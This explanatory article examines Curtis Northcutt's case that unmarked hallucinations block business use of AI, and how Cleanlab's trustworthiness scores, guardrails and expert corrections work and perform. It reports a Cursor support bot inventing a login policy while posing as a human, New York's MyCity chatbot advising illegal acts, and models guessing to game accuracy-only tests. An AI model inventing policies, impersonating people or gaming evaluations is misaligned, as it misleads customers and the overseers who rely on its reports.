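# Curtis Northcutt on hallucination and trust as the barrier to business use of AI

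## What Northcutt argues, and how the argument changed from 2023 to 2026

Curtis Northcutt is an American computer scientist who co-founded Cleanlab, a San Francisco company that sold software for finding errors in data and in the output of AI systems. He was its chief executive until January 2026, when it was bought by Handshake, a jobs network that also supplies training data to AI laboratories. Since 2023 he has argued that businesses hold back from using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they cannot tell which answers are wrong. He thinks more capable models alone will not remove that obstacle.

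Northcutt grew up in rural Kentucky, the son of a mailman. As a doctoral student at MIT, he tried to catch people who earned online-course certificates by opening a second account to collect the answers. He told the podcast Datacast that he realised through this work that machine learning had no solution for training on data full of mistakes. His answer, confident learning, finds mislabelled items in a dataset. A model estimates how probable each label is for each item, and the method flags items where the model assigns a high probability to a label other than the recorded one. Northcutt released the method as free software and in 2021 founded Cleanlab with two other MIT PhDs.

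A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. Capability is what a model can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it does it. A model that solves a hard tax problem one day and gets the same problem wrong the next is capable but unreliable, and a company that has to file the return cares mostly about reliability.

### The argument step by step

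Northcutt has made the case in pieces, in letters, interviews and a conference talk. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. A language model writes with the same fluency whether its answer is right or wrong.
2. The person reading therefore cannot see which answers are wrong.
3. Casual testing does not help much, because a handful of correct answers persuades the testers that the rest will be correct too.
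4. So a company either keeps the model away from work where mistakes are expensive, or puts it in production (live use with real customers or real work) and suffers for it.

Northcutt's argument depends mostly on readers being unable to tell which answers are wrong. Companies already live with mistakes. His example of messy data, in Infinite Curiosity Pod's *LLM Data Frontiers*, is a hospital where doctors and nurses have made errors in the records. Staff can fix those errors if they know where they are. But if 3% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and nobody knows which 3%, somebody has to check every answer, and the chatbot saves very little work.

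The 3% is a real figure from the period. MIT Technology Review's *Chatbot answers are all made up*, an April 2024 interview with Northcutt, cites a study by the start-up Vectara in which chatbots invented information at least 3% of the time. The magazine's reporter thought most businesses would not accept that. That may be so, but it depends on the job. A 3% error rate could be ruinous in insurance claims but would matter little in first drafts of marketing copy.

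In October 2023, six months before the interview, Cleanlab announced $30 million in funding. Northcutt (2023) opens the announcement, *Letter from the CEO*, with a story about an elementary school teacher who made up answers to avoid the embarrassment of not knowing. Northcutt believed them as a child. He concluded that the ability to judge whether information is accurate matters more than a good memory, and that unlearning is harder than learning.

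In most of the letter, the language model is closer to the child, who learns wrong things from a bad source, than to the teacher bluffing in front of the class. Northcutt calls trust and reliability the biggest and most expensive problem in business AI, and he blames wrong labels, duplicates, outliers and ambiguous entries in companies' data. He mainly describes a product for cleaning that data. Only in the last paragraph does he introduce the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which gives a model's response a trustworthiness score from 0 to 1, meant to be lower when the response is more likely to be wrong.

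In the 2024 interview, bluffing became central to Northcutt's argument. He asked ChatGPT to count the n's in the word "enter". It correctly answered one, but after he repeated the question a few times, it answered two. Anyone who stopped after the first answer would have concluded that ChatGPT could do the task. Northcutt complained that data scientists make this mistake when "they try a few examples, and they think this works", and said that they then make bad business decisions.

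He put the same question to the TLM. It also found one, and scored the answer 0.63.

The answer that scored 0.63 was correct, although MIT Technology Review took the score as a sign that it should not be trusted. The score depends largely on how far several models, and reworded versions of the question, agree with one another, so a low score indicates doubt but does not establish an error. A company that discarded everything below 0.7 would have thrown away a correct answer here, and someone would have had to count the letters by hand. The demonstration is also thin evidence because it used only one question, which the vendor picked. It does show, as Northcutt intended, that ChatGPT gave no hint of its own inconsistency.

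Northcutt ended the interview by saying that hallucination is "not a large-language-model problem" but "an uncertainty problem". Language models do produce the false statements, but he presumably means that a wrong answer does much less damage when it is marked as doubtful, and that something outside the model can do the marking. This also explains why he would not expect better models to be enough, since even if a model made half as many errors, its errors would still be unmarked.

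That step is open to challenge, because a developer could train a model to flag its own doubts, and a company might stop caring where the remaining errors are if they were rare enough for the job. Nick McKenna, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, told the magazine he was optimistic that Northcutt's approach could be useful but doubted it would be perfect, because hallucinations "can creep in very subtly".

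Cleanlab aimed the product at expensive work. Asking several models the same question several times costs far more than asking one model once. The expense isn't justified for casual questions, but it may be when the alternative is a lawyer or an economist at $2,000 an hour. Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy, used the scores to decide which documents its staff should check by hand, and Northcutt estimated that this cut the workload by around 80%.

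### Air Canada, New York and Cursor

By 2025 Northcutt could cite public failures. The abstract of his talk on customer-support systems, on The AI Conference's *Curtis Northcutt* page, lists Air Canada's refund assistant, New York City's MyCity chatbot and the support agent for the coding tool Cursor. All three failures happened, but some support his argument better than others.

The Air Canada case is the weakest of them. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to Air Canada's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages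 and the rest in interest and fees (Rivers, 2024). Northcutt is right that the mistake cost the airline money, though the sum was about the price of one of Moffatt's two flights.

Northcutt also writes that the assistant "hallucinated" the policy, but the ruling does not establish that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An outdated script would have produced the same wrong reply every time, without the inconsistency that exposed ChatGPT in the "enter" demonstration.

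The ruling better supports a different part of the argument, that users can't tell which answers are wrong and the company pays for the errors. Air Canada said Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not, and that the airline was responsible for all of it.

MyCity is a closer example. New York launched the chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 to guide business owners through the city's rules, and promised them "actionable and trusted information". Allen reported for Reuters in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* that following some of its advice would have meant breaking the law. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling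 businesses to break the law* (2024), but left the tool online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) quotes a warning the city added, which told visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice.

New York kept the chatbot running for nearly two years after it was shown to give wrong answers, and it was still running when Mayor Adams left office. Early in 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end it and put its cost at around half a million dollars. Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot that was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026) notes that building the foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had not yet set a date for taking the bot down.

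Cursor, made by Anysphere, is the clearest case. In April 2025 the tool logged users out when they switched between devices. When they wrote to customer support, a bot named "Sam" emailed back that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, which did not exist. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported in Fortune that Anysphere co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for the incorrect response and said that staff were looking into a bug. According to CX Network, the correction took three hours.

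Northcutt says the episode "triggered a wave of user cancellations", but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. Goldman's article relies on reports of users cancelling, CX Network wrote that many threatened to, and the AI Incident Database's entry on the Cursor support bot uses the word "reportedly". None gives a count. Some of the anger was also about the bot posing as a person. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, pointed out that users hate being tricked in this way, and Sam would have tricked them even if its answers had been accurate.

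Northcutt writes that these failures "aren't edge cases", but three famous failures can't show how common failure is, because people remember them for how bad they were. In all three, the organisation went ahead and deployed the AI, so the cases illustrate what can happen to a company that takes the risk but give no evidence of how many companies stay away because of it. On that point, Goldman quotes Amr Awadallah, who said businesses are "extremely worried" that one hallucination, combined with a destructive action by an AI, could do them deep harm. Awadallah runs Vectara, which, like Cleanlab, sold hallucination protection.

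### From training data to agents and back again

The complaint about reliability hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. The proposed remedy changed several times, and the stages overlapped.

In a late 2023 interview with the Infinite Curiosity Pod, Northcutt talked mostly about training data. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an older one, or training it further on new data. Northcutt argued that every round carries forward the errors of the previous round and adds more. His examples of errors in the data included a telephone number filed among sentences that people had labelled by emotion, and a sentence about looking forward to a party labelled "sad". The worry is reasonable, but he gave no measurement of how much error survives, and further training on cleaned data can also correct earlier mistakes.

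In the spring of 2024, Northcutt was making both arguments. In *Cleanlab's Curtis Northcutt and Berkeley Research Group's Steven Gawthorpe on AI for Fighting Crime*, an NVIDIA podcast episode recorded at the company's conference, the subject was again finding and correcting errors in data. In the magazine interview, the subject was scoring outputs, and Gawthorpe appeared as a satisfied customer.

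By the 2025 talk, the buyers were building AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps using tools such as databases or other software. Northcutt now offered more than a score. He proposed to run trust checks on responses as the system produced them, and to add guardrails, automatic checks that can block or replace a response before the user sees it. Experts would supply verified answers, and the software would help find out why an answer had gone wrong. Many support systems search a company's documents and then write a reply from what they find, so the fault may lie in a poor search or a missing page, which improving the model would not fix.

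This is a better account of how support systems fail than the one in the 2023 letter. The sales claims also became stronger. The talk's title offers "guarantees", and the abstract promises "expert-verified, zero-hallucination responses". Northcutt had been more careful about dataset errors on Datacast, saying it would be "insane" to promise to find every one. A company can plausibly keep the zero-hallucination promise for answers that an expert has checked, but the earlier caution applies to anything the agent writes by itself.

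Northcutt also voiced a broader worry around the same time. An automated summary of the October 2025 podcast episode *The Truth About AI, Creativity & Human Intelligence* describes him as less concerned about a robot uprising than about AI that subtly biases people's decisions without anyone detecting it. His quoted answer on whether dependence on AI will affect human cognition is "it's a guarantee", although he found it harder to say whether cognition would decline. As in his business argument, the person relying on the machine does not notice the error. A gradual slant in people's judgement is harder to check than a false refund policy, which can be compared with the real one. Comparing models with one another would not expose a slant they all shared.

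Handshake then acquired Cleanlab for an undisclosed price (MergerLinks, 2026). Handshake had started as a platform for student job seekers and later moved into supplying experts to help AI laboratories train their models, as its investor Kleiner Perkins describes in *The Expert Network Behind Handshake AI's Model Training* (2025). In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) told Cleanlab's business customers that reliability remained their biggest problem and was "only getting worse". He said the new plan was to go "upstream" and make sure that the most advanced models learn from the highest-quality data.

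He gave no figures for "getting worse". The phrase could mean that models are making more mistakes, or that they are making fewer but companies are giving them so much more work, with so much more at stake, that the total damage grows. These problems call for different remedies, and only measurement could show which is happening.

The move is also hard to reconcile with Northcutt's 2024 view that hallucination is an uncertainty problem and not a problem with language models. On that view, the remedy belongs outside the model, and a company can buy it whatever model it uses. If the remedy is better training data, the laboratories will build it into their next release. The choice of buyer is also odd. According to the undated show notes to Audible's *No Job Is Safe Anymore*, from his time as Cleanlab's chief executive, Northcutt predicted that human labelling would not survive the next two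 to five years, yet Handshake's AI business depends on paying people for their knowledge. This may not be a contradiction, because routine labelling and expert work are different trades.

At every stage, Northcutt's diagnosis matched what his company was selling. This does not prove him wrong, since a founder who believes a diagnosis will naturally build a product around it. The positions can also be compatible, because better data reduces errors and scoring helps locate the ones that remain. Northcutt does not make that argument in the 2026 letter. He promises that the free data-cleaning package will stay open-source, and does not mention the Trustworthy Language Model by name.

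## Scoring every answer for uncertainty: how it works and how well

Cleanlab's trustworthiness score grew out of BSDetector, a research method that Northcutt's colleagues developed. Chen and Mueller (2023) describe it in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*. It is meant to estimate how far to trust an answer from any language model, including models that outsiders can use only by sending text and reading the reply, as with most commercial ones. BSDetector combines two signals: whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, and whether it rates the answer as correct when asked to check it.

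### From one answer to one number

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a coat, and the model replies "30 days". BSDetector keeps this as the original answer and sends the question to the model five more times. For these repeats, it raises the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and prompts for step-by-step reasoning so that the answers can vary.

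It then compares each new answer with the original in two ways. A small separate model estimates the probability that the two answers contradict each other, and s is 1 minus that probability. The other measure, r, is 1 if the answers match exactly and 0 if they don't. Chen and Mueller included r because the small model can misjudge one-word answers. Together they give each new answer a similarity:

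o = 0.8s + 0.2r

The average of the five values is the observed consistency, O.

Next, BSDetector shows the model its original answer and asks whether it is correct, incorrect or "I am not sure". A follow-up asks whether the model is really sure. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and the average of the two replies is the self-reflection certainty, S. The final score is:

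C = 0.7O + 0.3S

Suppose three of the five new answers are also "30 days", so each has o = 1. The other two are "60 days", with s = 0.1 and r = 0, so each has o = 0.08. O is the average of the five, 3.16 / 5 = 0.632. If the model's first rating of its own answer is "correct" and its second is "not sure", S is 0.75 and C is about 0.67.

Now suppose the shop cut the period to 14 days last month, but the model learned the old rule. All five new answers are "30 days", the model judges its answer correct both times, and C is 1, so a false statement gets the highest possible score. Chen and Mueller acknowledge that a model can repeat the same nonsense every time, and they count on self-reflection to catch it. But they give self-reflection limited weight, so C would still be 0.7 even if the model judged its answer incorrect both times.

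The method works best when a model lacks the information it needs and makes something up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked three times for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. Asking again would expose that kind of error immediately. A team that included Jannik Kossen of Oxford took a similar approach in a study for Nature. According to Scientific American, the team was looking for "confabulations", meaning arbitrary wrong statements, rather than errors that come from bad training data or failed reasoning. Quoting an outdated returns policy is an error of the kind they left out.

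### What Cleanlab added

The Trustworthy Language Model is a product that builds on this method with more checks. In the spring of 2024, according to MIT Technology Review, it sent each question to five versions of DBRX, an open model from Databricks, and could also have the models comment on one another's answers. Cleanlab's *Check every response generated by AI*, a later product page, lists self-reflection, consistency and token probabilities, along with "proprietary" methods that it does not explain. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and a low probability for the ones it chose suggests it was close to writing something else.

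Buyers therefore had to trust part of the score without being able to check it. Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), a code repository created in December 2025, has an open-source licence, so outsiders can now inspect the released version.

Cleanlab justifies the extra components by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Athalye, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model*, a company article that Northcutt co-wrote, call them known and unknown unknowns. A known unknown arises when a question is visibly vague, such as when a customer asks "how long do I have?" without saying for what. An unknown unknown arises when the model answers a question unlike anything it saw in training. They write that token probabilities and a model's rating of itself capture only the known kind, while TLM captures both.

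Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in a survey by university researchers titled *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, divide the two kinds of uncertainty differently, by whether more data would help. Training can fill a gap in knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), but it can't settle what a vague question means (aleatoric uncertainty). They link hallucination mainly to gaps in knowledge, so Cleanlab is trying to measure the right thing, though tests are needed to show whether it succeeds. The old returns policy is hard to classify under either account, because the question is clear and the model has plenty of data, all of it out of date.

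### The 2024 tests

Athalye and colleagues tested TLM with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on five sets of questions. Each question had one known right answer, and they marked responses against it without using another model as judge. They compared TLM's scores with token probabilities and with GPT-4's rating of its own answers.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

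| Question set | GPT-4 accuracy | TLM accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, self-rating | AUROC, TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 84.7% | 84.8% | 0.704 | 0.623 | 0.812 |
| ARC (school multiple choice) | 94.6% | 94.9% | 0.755 | 0.659 | 0.861 |
| SVAMP (elementary maths) | 90.7% | 91.7% | 0.943 | 0.793 | 0.973 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.5% | 55.6% | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.994 |
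| Diagnosis (illness from symptoms) | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.711 |

TLM ranked answers better than both competing methods on every dataset. It was much less useful for improving answers, which it does by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. That added nine points on GSM8K and almost nothing on TriviaQA, presumably because when a model hasn't learned a fact, its candidates rarely include the right answer. Even on GSM8K, 44% of the answers were still wrong. But right answers almost always scored higher than wrong ones (AUROC 0.994), so a user would have known which answers to check.

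The diagnosis row is the most worrying because diagnosis is the closest of the five tasks to expensive professional work, and in roughly three out of ten pairs a wrong diagnosis scored at least as high as a right one. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are little guide to the accuracy of current models, but they show how much the quality of the score depends on the task.

AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. If Cleanlab halved every score, the ranking of the answers and the AUROC would stay the same, but answers that used to score 0.9 would score 0.45. Athalye and colleagues call TLM's scores "better-calibrated", but the results they give measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

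The 0.63 in Northcutt's "enter" demonstration therefore did not mean a 63% chance that the answer was correct. Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* treats scores below 0.7 as low and above 0.9 as high, but says that these cutoffs depend on the use and that scores can change from one run to the next. A company that wants to read the scores as probabilities has to compare them with answers it has already graded. Cleanlab's *Python API Reference for the Trustworthy Language Model* lists a separate version, TLM Calibrated, that adjusts the scores using a customer's existing ratings.

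### Newer models and longer answers

By late 2025 Cleanlab had turned to structured outputs, in which a model fills in named fields such as a vendor, a date and a total. *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on financial news, personal information, insurance claims and data tables. It reports that TLM detected errors with 25% greater precision and recall than the alternatives. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged.

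Cleanlab built this benchmark itself because it found that the answer keys of existing ones were full of mistakes, a problem Northcutt has long complained about in data. One answer key, for example, listed an exam date as a date of birth. Cleanlab made both the benchmark and the product that did best on it.

In one of Cleanlab's examples, a model processed an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024 and recorded a total of $1,530.50 and a date of 31 February. TLM scored the vendor 0.99 and the currency 0.98, but the amount 0.16 and the date 0.03. It scored the whole output 0.18.

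Goh and Mueller (2026) describe the method, CONSTRUCT, in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. It sends the finished output to a checking model in five simultaneous requests, each with different instructions. Some instructions call for a score for the whole document and others for a judgement on each field. CONSTRUCT combines the field scores into a document score using a harmonic average, which a single low value pulls down sharply. The four invoice scores have an ordinary average of 0.54, which looks like mild doubt, but a harmonic average of about 0.10. CONSTRUCT then averages scores obtained this way with the other document scores.

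CONSTRUCT's design is quite different from BSDetector's. It never asks for the answer again, so it drops observed consistency, which made up 70% of the 2023 score. It relies instead on an elaborate form of self-reflection, in which the model that checks the answer may differ from the one that wrote it. In 2023, self-reflection was the weaker of the two parts. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgement of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.506, about the same as chance. Goh and Mueller argue that self-reflection can be relied on now because models have become better at checking. Their results support this, since the small GPT-4.1-mini did all the checking, including of answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

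The benchmark also shows why companies might want a checker even for strong models. GPT-5 filled in 97.9% of the personal-information fields correctly, but each document had many fields, so it got everything right in only 46% of documents. No model completed more than 77% of documents without an error on any of the four datasets. At least 23% of documents therefore contained a mistake, so teams could not review by hand only the 1% to 5% of cases that Goh and Mueller suggest and safely automate the rest.

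Kang and colleagues, who are outside the company, compared 16 methods of scoring uncertainty, using a small Llama model and GPT-4o-mini. They did not test TLM, and they described BSDetector but left it out of the comparison. No method performed best in every test. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave an AUROC of 0.836 on trivia, second only to a method that needs training on marked answers. On school maths, the same request gave 0.652, the worst result of any method.

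The good trivia result is a little surprising, because Chen and Mueller had abandoned 0-to-100 ratings after finding that models nearly always rated themselves above 90. But a model that rates its right answers 97 and its wrong ones 93 ranks every right answer above every wrong one, even if its ratings are badly calibrated.

Every method performed poorly on long answers. When the models wrote biographies containing many facts, AUROC ranged from about 0.64 to 0.72. Customer-support replies and consultants' reports are more like biographies than trivia answers, so high scores on short questions may overstate how well these methods would work for businesses.

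### Subtle errors, shared errors and cost

The biography results give some weight to Nick McKenna's doubt, mentioned earlier, that scoring would catch subtle hallucinations. One wrong date in a page of accurate text barely changes how consistent the page looks. Goh and Mueller had the same difficulty with a checking model that judged a whole document, which tended to miss mistakes in particular fields. Scoring each field separately is a good solution when the output has fields. Ordinary prose first has to be split into claims, and somebody has to decide what counts as a claim.

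A deeper objection is that the checker may make the same mistake as the model it checks. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, 2026) that language models are "plausibility engines" and not "truth engines". Klein was talking about models in general, but if he is right, two models may well rate the same false statement as plausible.

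How much this matters depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, both will be wrong on 10%, and the user learns nothing from their agreement.

Some evidence suggests that errors differ between models. *Dealing with Hallucinations*, a practitioner's test of 11 models that sorted customer-support messages by topic, found that they tended to make mistakes on different messages. A talk summary from MLOps Community describes errors that can't be found by checking whether a model agrees with itself, and proposes additional cross-checks to find them. Kang and colleagues' comparison is less encouraging. A method that uses several models scored 0.933 on school maths with GPT-4o-mini, the best result in that test, but it was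 unremarkable on trivia and biographies.

Checking an answer with other models helps to the extent that the models differ. Five versions of DBRX are only weakly independent because they all come from one developer. GPT-4.1-mini is a more independent check on Gemini, although models from competing companies may still have learned from the same outdated web page.

BSDetector needs seven extra requests to score one answer: five repeats and two follow-up questions. Choosing the best of five answers takes about ten times the computation of producing one. Athalye and colleagues concede that the method's benefits require this extra computation.

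Northcutt's comparison with experts' fees may answer the complaint about cost, but it doesn't address the delay for a customer waiting for a chatbot, which Cleanlab later worked to reduce. CONSTRUCT runs its five checks in parallel and ignores any that take too long. Cleanlab's product page advertises response times as low as 300 milliseconds, without giving the accuracy at that speed. In its FAQ, Cleanlab recommends smaller models and simpler settings for faster results, and says these still catch "most" errors. It also recommends larger models for better scores. The published AUROC figures don't show how much accuracy buyers lose by choosing speed.

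### Training models to admit doubt

An alternative is to make the model itself answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature article that follows up OpenAI's 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have been rewarding models for answering anyway.

Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucinations to the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They prove, for a simplified setting, that the hallucination rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even when the data contain no errors, which is a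 problem for Northcutt's 2023 emphasis on cleaning data, because cleaning would remove only the mistakes that a model copies from its training data.

Later training could correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore does better, on average, by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

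They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini under such rules.

If this worked well enough, companies would have little need for a separate trustworthiness score. So far it has worked only partly. Kalai and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All four declined more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. These models, among the best available in late 2025, still badly overestimated the accuracy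 of their answers, even though they had been given the penalty for a mistake.

The same experiment provides the best independent support for Northcutt's kind of remedy. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. This method, a simpler version of BSDetector, reduced errors on the ordinary test but also lowered accuracy because it withheld some correct answers. Once the rules were stated, it improved all four models' results at every penalty.

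Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, think better tests would encourage developers to adopt such checks themselves. That conclusion would have been uncomfortable for Cleanlab, because a customer would then get the check along with the model.

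## Sending doubtful answers to people and automating the other checks

A low score is useful only once a company decides what to do with it. Northcutt and his colleagues propose setting a threshold. Answers that score above it go straight to the customer. When an answer scores below it, the system hands the question to a person, gives a safe stock reply or has the model try again.

NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model*, a tutorial for developers, builds a support assistant for an invented shop. The system replaces any answer that scores below 0.7 with an apology and a transfer to a member of staff. One customer asks for a refund simply because a product disappointed her. The assistant's answer follows the shop's policy, scores 0.92 and goes out. Another customer wants to return nose rings, and the assistant says the policy excludes jewellery. The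 policy excludes earrings but doesn't mention nose rings, and the answer scores 0.58, so the system replaces it. A third customer asks for a phone number. The assistant truthfully says it can't give one, but this answer scores 0.45 and the system replaces it too, though the transfer is roughly what the customer wanted.

Cleanlab's documentation page *Guardrails & Evaluations* lists 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as typical thresholds. Lim and Kong (2025) give an example in *Prevent Hallucinated Responses from any AI Agent* where the choice matters. An airline assistant looked up a travel advisory for Basel, found a warning about petty crime and reported it as a health advisory. That answer scored 0.72, so it would have reached the customer at NVIDIA's threshold but not at Lim and Kong's threshold of 0.9.

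### What moving the threshold does

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Staff review the 200 answers with the lowest scores, which contain 80 of the errors, and fix 90% of those, or 72. That leaves 28 wrong answers: the eight that staff missed and 20 that scored too high to be reviewed. If staff had picked 200 answers at random, they would have seen about 20 errors and fixed 18, leaving about 82.

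The result changes with the threshold and with the reviewers:

| Answers reviewed | Errors among them | Share of those that staff fix | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 90% | 28 |
| 200 | 80 | 60% | 52 |
| 400 | 92 | 90% | 17 |
| 400 | 92 | 75% | 31 |

If the threshold is raised so that staff review 400 answers instead of 200, they see 12 more errors but also 188 more correct answers. If the extra reading tires them enough that they fix only 75% of the errors they see, the company pays for twice the reviewing and ends up with more mistakes than before. With 200 answers reviewed, even perfect reviewers would leave 20 errors, because those errors are in answers nobody reviews.

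### The savings claimed

Northcutt's figure of about 80% less work at Berkeley Research Group comes from a search for health-care compliance problems in tens of thousands of corporate documents, a job that can take skilled staff weeks. Steven Gawthorpe, the firm's associate director, instead says in a testimonial printed by Athalye and colleagues that several of the firm's workflows "can now be 80% automated". Northcutt also told MIT Technology Review about a large bank, which he identified only as a competitor of Goldman Sachs. The bank was searching around 100,000 documents for references to insurance claims, and the scores cut the number that staff had to check by more than half.

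Outsiders can't check either figure, because the documents are private. Neither Northcutt nor Gawthorpe says how many errors remained in the documents that nobody read. That number matters because any firm can cut its checking by 80% if it ignores the errors it would miss.

The third claim is easier to test. On the SVAMP maths problems, Athalye and colleagues report that a team could get close to zero errors by inspecting about 20% of GPT-4's answers, starting with those that have the lowest trustworthiness scores. The team would have to inspect nearly 40% if it used token probabilities instead, and 90% if it used GPT-4's ratings of its own answers. The problems and the scoring code are public, so anyone can run the same comparison on a newer model.

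Having to review only 20% of the answers is a good result. GPT-4 got about 9% of the problems wrong, so even a score that identified the errors perfectly would have required staff to inspect 9%. But the calculation assumes that reviewers fix every error they see, and the score worked unusually well on SVAMP. On the diagnosis questions, staff would have had to review far more of the answers.

### Guardrails and reusable corrections

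Northcutt wants software to do as much of the remaining quality control as possible. The threshold in NVIDIA's shop is one guardrail. Cleanlab also offers guardrails that match fixed patterns, such as credit card numbers, and others that use a model to judge a reply against a written standard, such as whether its tone suits the brand.

Other checks run after the reply has gone out and help engineers find the cause of a failure. One estimates whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. Another, groundedness, estimates whether those documents support the reply. If the documents were sufficient but didn't support the reply, the model is probably at fault. If they weren't sufficient, either the search missed the right page or the company never wrote one. In an example on Cleanlab's product page, a customer asks about returning opened toothbrushes, and the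 assistant quotes the general 30-day rule because the search missed the relevant one. Like the trustworthiness score, these checks can't detect that a company's page is out of date.

Once someone finds a bad answer, an expert can correct it for future customers. *Expert Answers* (Kong and Thyagarajan, 2025) describes software that groups similar failed questions so that an expert can start with the most common ones. The expert writes one answer, and the system reuses it word for word whenever a later question matches. For example, "What's the daily withdrawal limit?" and "How much cash can I take out in one day?" would get the same reply. In a pilot of more than 1,000 interactions at an unnamed financial institution, the assistant declined to answer about a tenth as often as before.

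That pilot shows that the assistant became more forthcoming, but not that it became more accurate. The wording of a stored answer is safe, but the system can still match it to the wrong case. For example, the correct withdrawal limit for a personal account is wrong if the system gives it to a business customer. Every stored answer about a policy also needs replacing when the policy changes.

Cleanlab's other form of correction is advice that the system adds to the model's instructions in similar situations. In *Expert Guidance*, Mueller, Tkachenko and colleagues (2025) describe an airline assistant that mistook "Airwheel", a brand of motorised suitcase, for a mobility device until a person explained what it was. With 13 pieces of advice, an airline assistant's success rate rose from 76% to 90% on 218 customer interactions. The tests before and after the advice used the same interactions,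 so if the experts wrote it after seeing the failures among them, the 90% partly reflects performance on questions the assistant had already had help with.

In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), Northcutt compares this to managing staff, saying that agents improve "the same way you develop people: through feedback", and not by retraining them every few months. The comparison is useful but overstates what the software can do. A new employee who learns that one product is exempt from the returns policy may wonder whether similar products are too. A correction in Cleanlab's system doesn't change the underlying model, and it helps only when the software detects that it applies.

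*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on a customer-support pilot in the United States, reports that staff feedback raised the helpfulness of replies by 8.4%. The system used the feedback to update its models, and shortened the retraining cycle from months to weeks. The paper therefore supports Northcutt on feedback, but gives retraining a larger role than he does.

Northcutt expects the work of support staff to change. He told Garrepy, in *Agentic panic?*, that people at one large support organisation had stopped answering every ticket and started correcting the AI, each becoming "a manager of the AI responses". He expects the remaining jobs to require more skill, though there may be fewer of them as people leave. Kong (2025), in *Managing AI Agents in Production*, divides the work among more roles, with product owners setting the guardrails, engineers investigating failures and subject experts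 supplying the right answers.

### When the AI acts as well as answers

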